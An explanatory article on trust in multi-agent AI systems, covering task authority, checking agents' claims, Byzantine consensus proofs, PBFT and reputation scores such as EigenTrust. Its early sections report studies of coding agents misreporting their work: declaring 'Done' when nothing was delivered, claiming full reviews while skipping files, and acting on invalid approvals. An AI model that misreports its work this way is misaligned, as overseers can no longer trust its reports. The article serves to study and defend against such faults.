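# Trust between AI agents: who has authority over a task, how claims are checked and how faulty agents are isolated

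## The three decisions a coordinator has to make about other agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job. An agent here means a program that plans and acts towards a goal with some independence. Engineers built such systems long before chatbots, and the agents mostly exchanged messages in fixed formats. Many agents now run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and they hand each other work and results in ordinary prose. This makes them easy to combine, but often the only evidence an agent has of another agent's work is that agent's own account.

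*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes a trade-off in using several agents. They cover more ground and can specialise, but a faulty result from one can cascade through the rest.

### Coordinators, chains and peers

How far a faulty result spreads depends partly on which agents communicate with each other. In a system with a central coordinator, one agent (or an ordinary program) splits the job, hands out the parts and combines the results. Responsibilities are usually clear, but if the coordinator accepts a false claim, the whole system acts on it. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and the last agent may never see what the first one wrote. In a group of peers, agents share information as equals and none has built-in authority over another, so they need a way to settle disagreements, such as a vote. Real systems mix these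 arrangements.

Chains have their own weakness because the agents in the middle can reword what they pass on. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent claims to an agent along different routes and counted how often the system then took an action that the facts did not justify. When the wording of the final message was fixed, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed an effect of ten percentage points or more. When the agents in between could rewrite the message, ten of 27 did, and the direction of the effect depended on the model. In one setting, the same change of route cut the rate of unjustified actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. The rewriting runs changed both route and wording, so they can't prove that the wording caused these effects, but the fixed-message runs make it the more likely cause.

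### A software release with one false report

Suppose a coordinator and seven agents are preparing a new version of a payments program. Two agents write code. One runs the tests, one reviews the code for security holes, one updates the documentation, one builds the installable package, and one puts it on the servers that customers use. The test agent reports that all tests pass, but three of the 400 fail.

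The coordinator has the report but did not watch the test run. If it accepts the report without checking it, the packaging agent builds a broken program and the deployment agent ships it, even though both do their own jobs correctly.

The example is invented, but the problem is common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 of coding agents' reports to real developers with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also examined a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down. In one of these, the agent merged some changes and passed 225 tests, but it pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done" when the work had not been delivered.

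### Assigning, accepting, overriding

The coordinator first decides which agent to give authority over a task. Authority is the recognised right to decide or act on that task, along with the permissions needed to do so. It can be narrow. For example, the test agent may make the final decision on whether a test passed but have no part in deciding whether to release.

Next the coordinator has to decide whether to accept a claim. If an agent reports that "all tests pass", the coordinator can act on that report, or it can read the test log, rerun the tests or ask another agent. The decision is hard because most failures aren't obvious. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of failures in the systems it tested were silent, meaning the output looked plausible but was unusable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports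 completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the release example. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a go/no-go check on shipping a payments service. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, the agents covered more files, but 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete (depending on the model) failed to disclose it. The researchers designed the jobs to strain an agent's thoroughness,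 so these rates are probably higher than for everyday work.

The last decision is what to do about a faulty agent. The coordinator can override it, which means replacing or blocking one of its decisions while it stays in the system. For example, the coordinator might rerun the tests, record "three failures" and let the test agent carry on. The coordinator can also quarantine the agent, cutting it off from messages, permissions or shared data until someone clears or removes it. Quarantine is the stronger remedy, but the team loses whatever the agent did well. It also doesn't correct claims that other agents have already accepted. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), agents can reinforce each other's errors and grow more confident in a wrong conclusion when nothing outside the group verifies their claims.

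### Trust as an estimate

All three decisions rest on trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". By that definition, a coordinator that ships based on the test agent's report trusts that agent, whether or not it has grounds to. The paper defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can *justifiably* be trusted.

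The justification is the hard part, and it helps to treat trust as an estimate of the probability, given the evidence so far, that a particular agent will do a particular kind of task correctly. A reputation score, computed from the agent's past conduct, is one way to estimate this probability.

The restriction to one kind of task matters because, in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, how many files a model opened depended strongly on its job. Doing the work and reporting on it are also separate skills, as the agent with its 225 passing tests illustrates. Models also mislead in different ways. When Grok-4.6 left a review incomplete, it falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of cases and didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never just omitted the gap, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of cases. A coordinator that counted only false statements would rate Grok far too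 highly.

With an estimate in hand, the decision about a claim becomes a small calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *c* the cost of a check that would expose the falsehood. Checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the coordinator puts *p* at 0.95 for the test agent, a broken release takes 600 minutes to repair, and rerunning the tests takes 10. The expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes, so the coordinator should rerun them. If the documentation agent is equally reliable but its mistakes take only 20 minutes to fix, the expected loss is one minute, so the coordinator should skip a ten-minute check.

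Shi and colleagues propose a related rule for permissions, which divides trust by the risk of the action and compares the ratio with two thresholds. The agent proceeds if the ratio is above the higher threshold, a person decides if it falls between the two, and the system blocks the action if it is below the lower one. Both rules depend on the accuracy of their inputs.

### Who is speaking, what it may do, and whether it is right

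Trust is different from authentication and authorisation, both of which an ordinary program can check exactly. Authentication establishes who is speaking, for instance through a digital signature that only the test agent can produce. Authorisation determines what that agent may do. For example, it may write to the test record but not deploy. Neither check shows whether the tests passed. The false report in the example passes both, because it carries a valid signature and comes from the agent whose job is to report on tests.

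According to Shi and colleagues, security engineers long treated authorisation as a stand-in for trust because they assumed that a program with the right permissions would behave predictably. That assumption fails for language-model agents. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise a meeting or to find password-reset links, depending on the text it has just read.

They also offer a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. Such a program would solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes), which is known to be impossible. The proof does not rule out certifying particular agents.

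 The result concerns prediction, and a gate that inspects each action as it arrives does not need to predict anything.

Zhu and colleagues built a gate of this kind. Their standard case is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent may carry the message "approved", another may have the right to sign approvals, and a third may be able to request the payment. Before any money moves, the payment tool checks the signatures against a policy, such as requiring two of three named signers. When the researchers supplied invalid proofs of approval, Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, but the tool carried out none of the requests. This is a good reason to put the gate outside the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) criticizes current agent frameworks for leaving the model to guard authority.

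The gate can't catch a false claim that has enough valid signatures, though. In a test with Llama alone, no false claim led to an action while the attacker controlled fewer signers than the policy required. Once the attacker controlled enough of them, every false claim went through.

Credentials can also make an agent more credulous. In another of the experiments, adding an authenticated delegation of authority made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 33 to 42 points more likely to choose the action when the claim was false, and the increase was about the same when it was true. The agents could not tell the two cases apart, so the extra confidence came from the credential alone. In a later test that presented only the sender's identity, however, Nemotron became less willing to act, so credentials do not always have this effect.

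### Four kinds of fault

What a coordinator should do about a false or missing report depends on what went wrong. Avižienis and colleagues separate three stages. A fault is the cause, an error is the resulting wrong state inside the system, and a failure is the moment when the service itself goes wrong. In the release example, a badly written test command could be the fault, the entry "all tests pass" in the shared record the error, and customers' payments not going through the failure. The coordinator's chance to step in lies between the last two. (In everyday use, and in two of the names below, "error" just means a mistake.)

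The simplest fault is a stopping fault, in which the agent goes silent. For example, the test agent crashes after 250 tests and sends no report. The coordinator can detect this by setting a deadline, provided that it doesn't treat silence as a sign of success.

An agent makes an honest error when it gives everyone the same wrong report and nothing has set it up to mislead. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that read only the summary lines of a checking tool's output, saw that the check had run, and announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Asking such an agent again may well produce the same answer, but reading the unfiltered log would show whether the check had passed.

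A Byzantine fault is a fault of any kind, including one where an agent tells different participants different things. The test agent might tell the coordinator that everything passes while telling a coding agent that three tests fail. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which imagines generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, they can agree only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. An agent with a Byzantine fault need not be malicious, since a broken component can also send conflicting messages.

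Correlated error is a mistake that several agents make together because they share a model, data or context. Suppose the coordinator asks the security reviewer to confirm the test report, and both agents misread the log in the same way. Their agreement looks like confirmation and is worth very little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two agents wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then both accept it with probability

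*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two agents have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both miss the problem 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured between models' text answers, both miss it 2.1% of the time. The worst case is 5%, when the less accurate agent catches nothing that the more accurate one misses.

Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope, because their errors are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even across companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families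 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagree on some of the questions, so a few of the 51 may be debatable. Reading test logs is also a different task from answering language questions, so the exact figures can't be assumed to carry over.

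### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what must happen when its assumptions hold. Lamport and colleagues' solution for unsigned messages assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it and that a missing message can be detected. A system that breaks any of these assumptions loses the guarantee. A controlled experiment can show that one change makes a difference, but it does not establish how often the problem occurs in working systems, as Zhu and colleagues say of their own synthetic tasks. Simulated communities let researchers watch many agents interact over a long period, under rules the researchers chose. Field observations, such as the sample of 435 work reports, show what happens in real use, though they usually do not establish the cause and miss whatever was not recorded.

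## Proofs about reaching agreement when some participants lie

One way to make a computer system reliable is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. The vote works only if all the working processors start from the same input, and a faulty component can send different inputs to different processors. So before they vote, the processors need consensus, a procedure that gets all the working participants to settle on the same value. Since around 1980, computer scientists have been proving theorems about when consensus is possible. The theorems also hold for software agents that satisfy the assumptions.

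### Why three participants cannot tolerate one liar

Lamport and colleagues reduce the Byzantine generals problem to one in which a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to some lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

Take a commander and two lieutenants, and suppose that one of the three is a traitor. Their messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what someone else said. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

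- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must then attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 2, so it has to attack in both cases. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 receives "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning it has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, and no procedure can prevent it.

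In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one. Until then, engineers had generally assumed they could.

The general bound follows from a neat trick. Suppose someone had a procedure that let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each playing the part of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the procedure would still work, and three generals would have coped with one traitor. That is impossible, so the six-general procedure can't exist. The same argument works for any number of traitors *f*, and it shows that the number of participants *n* must satisfy

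*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Four participants, and signed messages

Four generals are enough to reach agreement when one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 holds two copies of the true order and one false report, so it follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values, all three lieutenants end up with the same three values. No value has a majority, so they all use the default, "retreat".

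With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on the messages that other lieutenants relayed to them, and the number of messages grows quickly. For seven generals, two of them traitors, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

Signatures that nobody can forge change the result, because a traitor can no longer misquote anyone. Loyal lieutenants can then agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. If the orders are signed in the earlier example of three generals with a traitorous commander, the lieutenants can swap them, and each then holds both "attack" and "retreat" signed by the commander. They now know that the commander is the traitor, and they reach agreement by applying the same fixed rule for conflicting orders.

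If the participants then take a majority vote using everyone's values, the honest ones still have to outnumber the faulty ones, which takes 2*f* + 1 participants. Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives this figure for signed messages.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

These solutions need participants to notice when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on how long messages take. The internet has no such limit. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol, usually called PBFT, in which message delays, however long, can stop progress but can't make honest participants disagree.

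PBFT keeps a copy of a service on each of 3*f* + 1 machines, of which at most *f* are faulty. The honest machines all carry out the same requests in the same order, so their copies stay identical. One machine acts as leader and proposes the order.

Suppose the seven agents in the release example each keep a copy of the release record, and at most two of them are faulty. Then *f* = 2, and the quorum (the number of matching votes the protocol requires before it acts) is 2*f* + 1 = 5. Adding an entry works as follows:

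1. The coordinator sends the leader a signed request, such as "record version 3 as approved".
2. The leader gives the request the next free number, say 12, and sends the proposal to the other six agents. An agent accepts it only if the signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different request as number 12 from this leader.
3. Each agent that accepts the proposal sends a "prepare" message to all the others. When an agent holds the proposal and four matching prepare messages, it knows that five agents, counting the leader, support this request as number 12.
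4. That agent then sends everyone a "commit" message. Once it has five matching commits, including its own, and has finished entries 1 to 11, it carries out the request.
5. Every agent reports the result directly to the coordinator, which accepts it when three reports match. At most two agents are faulty, so at least one of the three reports is honest.

The scheme is safe because any two quorums share at least one honest agent. Any two groups of five among seven agents have at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members in common, and at most two of those are faulty. A faulty leader can tell some agents "approved" and others "rejected", but an honest agent never supports two different requests under the same number from the same leader, so the leader can't collect five supporters for both.

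With seven agents, two of them faulty, a quorum must have exactly five members. Two quorums of four might share only one agent, which could be faulty. A quorum of six would let the two faulty agents block every decision by staying silent.

PBFT needs 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones, even though it uses signatures. Suppose there are seven agents and up to two are faulty. An agent can't wait for more than five answers, because the other two might never come. But the two silent agents might be honest and slow, in which case two of the five that answered could be faulty. The three honest answers have to outnumber those two, so with *n* participants, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*.

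### Replacing a faulty leader

A faulty leader can also do nothing, so each agent starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the agent has carried out the request, the agent stops taking part under the current leader and sends everyone a vote to replace it. The vote includes the signed messages for every recent request that reached the end of step 3.

The next leader comes from a fixed rotation. It needs five votes, including its own. It then sends out all the votes and a list of the entries the group has to process again. The other agents work out the list for themselves from the same votes, so the new leader can't drop an entry unnoticed.

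No entry that an honest agent has carried out is lost. If an honest agent carried out entry 12, it had received five commits, at least three of them from honest agents that had finished step 3. The new leader has votes from five of the seven agents. Since 3 + 5 is more than 7, at least one of those three honest agents voted, and its vote contains the evidence for entry 12.

The two faulty agents can't keep forcing changes of leader, because a change takes votes from at least three agents. Because the role rotates, the group can have at most two faulty leaders in a row. If a new leader also fails, the agents double their waiting time before trying the next one, so a temporary slowdown doesn't lead to endless changes.

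Castro and Liskov tested the protocol by building a file system on it. On a standard set of file operations, it took 3% longer than the ordinary file system on the same machines and 26% longer than their own software running without copies. Fault tolerance therefore slowed the system only modestly, but these tests included no faulty leader. The software couldn't yet replace one, although they had proved the full design correct.

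### Slow or dead

PBFT's timers can be wrong, since a leader that misses a deadline may just be slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that some version of this problem is unavoidable when there is no limit on how long a message or a step may take and the participants can't use clocks. Under these conditions, no deterministic procedure (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee that the participants ever reach a decision, even if every message arrives intact, nobody lies, and at most one participant can fail, by stopping without warning.

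The proof first shows that some set of initial votes leaves the result open. Suppose the initial votes always fixed the result. If votes that lead to "no" are changed one at a time until they lead to "yes", at some point changing a single participant's vote flips the result. Now suppose that this participant stops before sending anything. The others see the same messages whichever way it voted, so they must decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the flip.

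The harder part of the proof shows that a group whose result is still open can always stay undecided a little longer. If a message would settle the result by arriving now, other events can happen first so that it no longer settles the result when it arrives. Repeating this step gives a sequence of events in which every message eventually arrives but the group never decides.

The result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean real systems will get stuck. Fischer and colleagues point to ways around it, such as accepting a procedure that finishes with probability 1. PBFT relies on timing instead. Its agents never disagree, but they are sure to make progress only if message delays don't keep growing faster than the timers.

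Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), worked out how good a guess about failure has to be. In their design, each participant has a failure detector, which keeps a list of participants suspected of having crashed. A simple detector relies on regular "I am alive" messages. It adds a participant to the list if no message arrives in time. If one arrives later, the detector removes the participant from the list and allows it more time in future.

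Such a detector can keep making mistakes forever and still allow consensus, provided that most participants are working and the detector eventually meets two conditions. Each crashed participant must be permanently suspected by at least one working participant, and at least one working participant must no longer be suspected by any other working participant. If the detector doesn't meet these conditions, the group may fail to decide, but its members will still never decide on different values. These results cover only crashes, so the detector would not catch an agent that keeps sending "I am alive" while reporting false test results.

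A missed deadline is therefore good grounds for a coordinator to give the task to another agent, but it doesn't prove that the first agent has stopped. The late agent might finish and deploy its version after the replacement has deployed its own. Chandra and Toueg mention a system called Isis that dealt with false suspicions of a crash by making the suspected participant crash.

### Agreeing on a number across a network

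PBFT requires every agent to exchange messages with every other agent, and its votes have to match exactly. Neither requirement suits a large network of sensors or robots that communicate only with their neighbours and need to agree on a number, such as a temperature or a heading. Each node can instead repeatedly replace its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values, but then a single node that never changes its value can pull all the others to that value, whatever it is.

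LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a trimming rule called W-MSR (short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). Each node assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are faulty. In every round it does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the *F* largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the smallest of the values below its own.
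3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left.

Suppose *F* = 1 and a node with the value 5 receives 1, 4, 6, 7 and 20. It discards 1 and 20 and averages 4, 5, 6 and 7, which gives 5.5. A plain average of all six values would be about 7.2.

Trimming can also discard so many values that the nodes never agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node receives values from every other node in its group and from two nodes in the other. All the nodes in a group start at the same value, but the two groups start at different values, and *F* is 2. Each node discards both outside values because they differ from its own, so no node ever changes its value, even though none is faulty and the network is densely connected.

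To avoid this, enough nodes must receive values from enough nodes outside their own group. The exact condition, called (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robustness, is that for every pair of non-overlapping groups, either every node in one of the groups receives values from at least *F* + 1 nodes outside its own group, or at least *F* + 1 nodes across the two groups do. When at most *F* nodes in a fixed network are faulty, and each faulty node sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR makes the honest nodes' values converge if and only if the network meets this condition.

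Under this condition, a group of seven agents that all hear from one another can tolerate three faulty members. The number is higher than the Byzantine bound of two only because this condition assumes a faulty agent sends everyone the same value. LeBlanc and colleagues also give the condition for faulty agents that can send different values to different neighbours. Under that condition, the group can tolerate only two, as in PBFT.

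Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, checked the main theorem with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They confirmed the theorem, but had to fill gaps in the original proof and correct the theorem's imprecise use of "for all" and "there exists". Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that informal reasoning about such algorithms is unusually prone to error.

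The theorem is harder to apply. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary network is robust, although they showed how to build a robust one. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) objects that such strict conditions may be hard for real networks to meet.

Even when W-MSR works, it guarantees only that the final value falls between the honest nodes' lowest and highest starting values. A faulty node can still steer the group to any point in that range by picking a value and holding it. This does little harm when the honest estimates are close together, but if they range from "ship today" to "wait a month", the faulty node effectively makes the decision.

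### Agreement is not truth

None of these procedures checks whether the agreed value is correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data, and that a solution to the generals problem only ensures that every processor uses the same data. In the release example, all seven agents could follow PBFT perfectly and agree to record the test agent's false report that all tests pass, and every copy of the record would then contain that report.

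Voting can help with truth if each agent examines the evidence for itself. Suppose seven agents each judge whether the release is safe, a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of them are wrong is

C(7, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of seven. The majority is wrong when *k* is 4 or more. Adding up those cases gives 2.87% + 0.43% + 0.04% + 0.001%, or about 3.3%. The vote has cut the error rate by a factor of six.

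Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a misleading log that all seven read. In 10% of cases, this cause misleads everyone at once. In the other 90%, the agents make independent errors at some rate *q*. Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time overall, so

0.1 + 0.9 × *q* = 0.2, which gives *q* = 1/9, or about 11.1%.

Putting 1/9 in place of 0.2 in the formula (and 8/9 in place of 0.8) gives a wrong majority 0.40% of the time. The total is therefore

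0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0040 = 0.1036, or about 10.4%.

Each agent is as accurate as before, but the majority is wrong about three times as often. Adding agents barely helps, because the error rate can't fall below the 10% of cases in which all the agents are misled. A stricter quorum doesn't solve the problem either. If the group needs five matching votes to act, it settles on the wrong answer about 0.5% of the time when errors are independent and 10.0% with the shared cause.

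The example is fairly pessimistic because it implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two agents' errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.25. If the shared cause is just common enough to produce that correlation, the majority is wrong about 7.0% of the time, still twice the rate for independent errors.

### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees require a limit on the number of faulty agents, which someone has to choose in advance. PBFT with seven agents is safe with two faulty ones, but it has no way to detect that there is a third. The limit is plausible only if agents fail independently. Castro and Liskov assume that they do, and advise running different software on each machine, with different passwords and administrators. Running seven copies of one language model with the same instructions is nearly the opposite of what they advise, since a single misleading document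 could affect them all.

Using different software is only a partial remedy. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper, notes that separate developers tend to make similar mistakes in the difficult parts of a program.

The agreement protocols also assume a fixed list of participants. In PBFT, every machine has the others' public keys and uses them to check who sent each vote. If one party could join under many names, it could cast more votes than the protocol's limit on faulty participants allows (a Sybil attack).

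PBFT also has to compare answers exactly. Its machines must be deterministic, so that two honest copies given the same request produce the same result. Language-model agents often give different results for the same request. For example, two correct reviews of the same code will use different words, and PBFT would count them as different answers.

Castro and Liskov have a partial solution for values that naturally vary, such as the time of day. The leader proposes one value, and the others check it by a fixed rule before accepting it. This could work for agents if the proposal is something a program can check, such as a test result. For free text, the agents would need another way to decide whether two answers match.

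### Masking a fault or identifying its author

Most of these methods mask faults, meaning that the group gets the right result despite the faulty member, but they don't necessarily reveal which member was faulty. In the four-general solution, Lieutenant 2 may receive two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat". It knows it should attack, but it can't tell whether Lieutenant 3 lied or the commander sent Lieutenant 3 a different order. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) notes that W-MSR doesn't identify faulty nodes either. Its nodes discard extreme values whether or not they came from faulty neighbours.

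Castro and Liskov consider it an advantage that PBFT never has to exclude a machine. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, had to remove faulty machines to keep working, and identified them partly by their slow responses. An attacker could take over one machine, keep it behaving normally, and slow down the honest machines until the group expelled them.

A group of seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones. If it expels an honest agent by mistake, the remaining six may still include two faulty agents but can tolerate only one. A coordinator that quarantines agents on weak evidence can therefore make the group less safe than if it had done nothing.

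But masking has a drawback too, because the faulty agent stays in the group and counts toward the limit on faulty agents. If two of the seven are already faulty and nobody has noticed, a third fault removes the guarantee. Someone eventually has to find the faulty agents and repair or replace them.

If an agent signs conflicting reports for two recipients, anyone who holds both messages can prove that it contradicted itself. Checking the tests is the only way to catch an agent that signs the same false report for everyone, because its messages don't conflict.

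## Models of reputation and their limits

The agreement protocols give every member the same vote, regardless of how often it has been right. A coordinator choosing an agent for a task can do better by keeping a record of each agent's past performance and turning it into a score. Researchers have designed such reputation scores since the 1990s, mostly for online markets, file-sharing networks and communities of trading programs. The scores are easy to calculate, but it is much harder to stop agents from manipulating the records they are based on.

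### Marsh's formula

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, tried to define trust precisely enough to build it into a program. The thesis separates an agent's general readiness to trust anyone, its trust in one particular agent, and its trust in that agent for one particular job. Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport, for example, but not to fly the plane. The formula for trust in a particular job is

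situational trust = utility × importance × general trust,

where utility is what the trusting agent stands to gain, importance is how much the job matters to it, and general trust is its overall trust in the other agent. It goes ahead if the result is higher than

importance × risk ÷ (competence + general trust),

where competence is how good it believes the other agent to be at this job.

Suppose a coordinator is deciding whether to give a job to the test agent from the release example. It sets utility at 0.8, importance at 0.5 and general trust at 0.75, so situational trust is 0.3. It sets competence at 0.7. If the risk is 0.4, the threshold is about 0.14 and the coordinator assigns the job. If the risk is 1, the threshold rises to about 0.34 and the coordinator looks for another agent.

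Marsh discusses some odd results of the formula. Trust and utility can both be negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive, so an agent can end up "trusting" someone it distrusts to do a job that would harm it. The bigger difficulty is getting the numbers. Marsh suggests that an agent could average its trust values from similar past situations, or take the highest if it is an optimist and the lowest if it is a pessimist, but it still needs a way to get those earlier values.

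### Counting successes and failures

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, get the number from statistics. Before there is any evidence, their system treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success or failure then makes some reliabilities more likely than others. The resulting curve is called a beta distribution, and after *r* successes and *s* failures its average is

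(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer scores 0.5. An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures scores 9/12 = 0.75. An agent with one success and no failures scores 2/3, or about 0.67, although its plain success rate is 1.

This score can serve as the *p* in the rule for deciding whether to check a claim. In the release example, a false test report wastes 600 minutes and a check takes 10, so checking saves time on average until *p* reaches 59/60. A new test agent needs 58 successes in a row to reach that score.

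Agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old counts by *λ*. With *λ* = 0.9, the agent with 8 successes and 2 failures scores 0.79 if the failures came first and 0.66 if they came last.

The difference grows with longer records. In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, an agent receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. With no forgetting, its score is still 0.81 after the first five bad ratings and 0.5 after all 25. With *λ* = 0.9, the score drops from 0.91 to 0.56 after the first five bad ratings and to 0.14 after all 25.

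Forgetting also discards successes, which limits how high an agent can score. With *λ* = 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect agent can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92, and a coordinator using that score would never stop rerunning the tests.

A single score can also combine different kinds of work. Suppose an agent has done 100 documentation tasks, 90 of them well, and 10 security reviews, 2 of them well. Its combined score is 93/112, or 0.83, but its security review score is only 3/12, or 0.25. A coordinator that looked only at the combined score would give it the next security review. Separate scores avoid this mistake, but each is based on less evidence.

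### EigenTrust

The beta score is enough for a coordinator that sees plenty of results itself. In a large network, most agents have never dealt with each other and have to draw on other agents' experience. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where malicious members were handing out fake and infected files. EigenTrust weights each member's opinions by that member's own reputation. Because those reputations depend in turn on other members' opinions, the system repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

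Each agent *i* first takes its good transactions with agent *j*, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides by its total over all agents, so that its opinions add up to 1. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Without the division, a malicious agent could give its friends enormous ratings. The scores *t* are then updated by the formula

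new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *a* *p*ᵢ.

The long bracket adds up every agent's opinion of *i*, weighted by that agent's current score. The last term sets aside a fixed share *a* of all trust for a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's designers. The number *p*ᵢ is agent *i*'s portion of that share, which is zero for agents that aren't pre-trusted.

In an example with three agents, A, B and C, only A is pre-trusted and *a* = 0.2. A gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to C. B gives all of its trust to A, and C splits its trust equally between A and B. If A starts with all the trust, the first update leaves A with 0.2, B with 0.64 and C with 0.16. The second update gives 0.78, 0.19 and 0.03. The swings gradually shrink, and the scores settle at about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.09.

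Suppose C now creates a fake agent, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. If there were no share for pre-trusted peers (*a* = 0), any trust that reached C would stay with the pair, and they would end up with all of it. With *a* = 0.2, C ends up with 0.18 and D with 0.15. The pre-trusted share limits the damage, but C has still doubled its score by creating D. If A had given C no trust, C and D would both score zero however highly they rated each other.

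EigenTrust scores always add up to 1 across the network, so B's score of 0.38 does not mean B has a 38% chance of doing a job correctly. The scores can rank agents, but they can't be used in the rule for checking claims.

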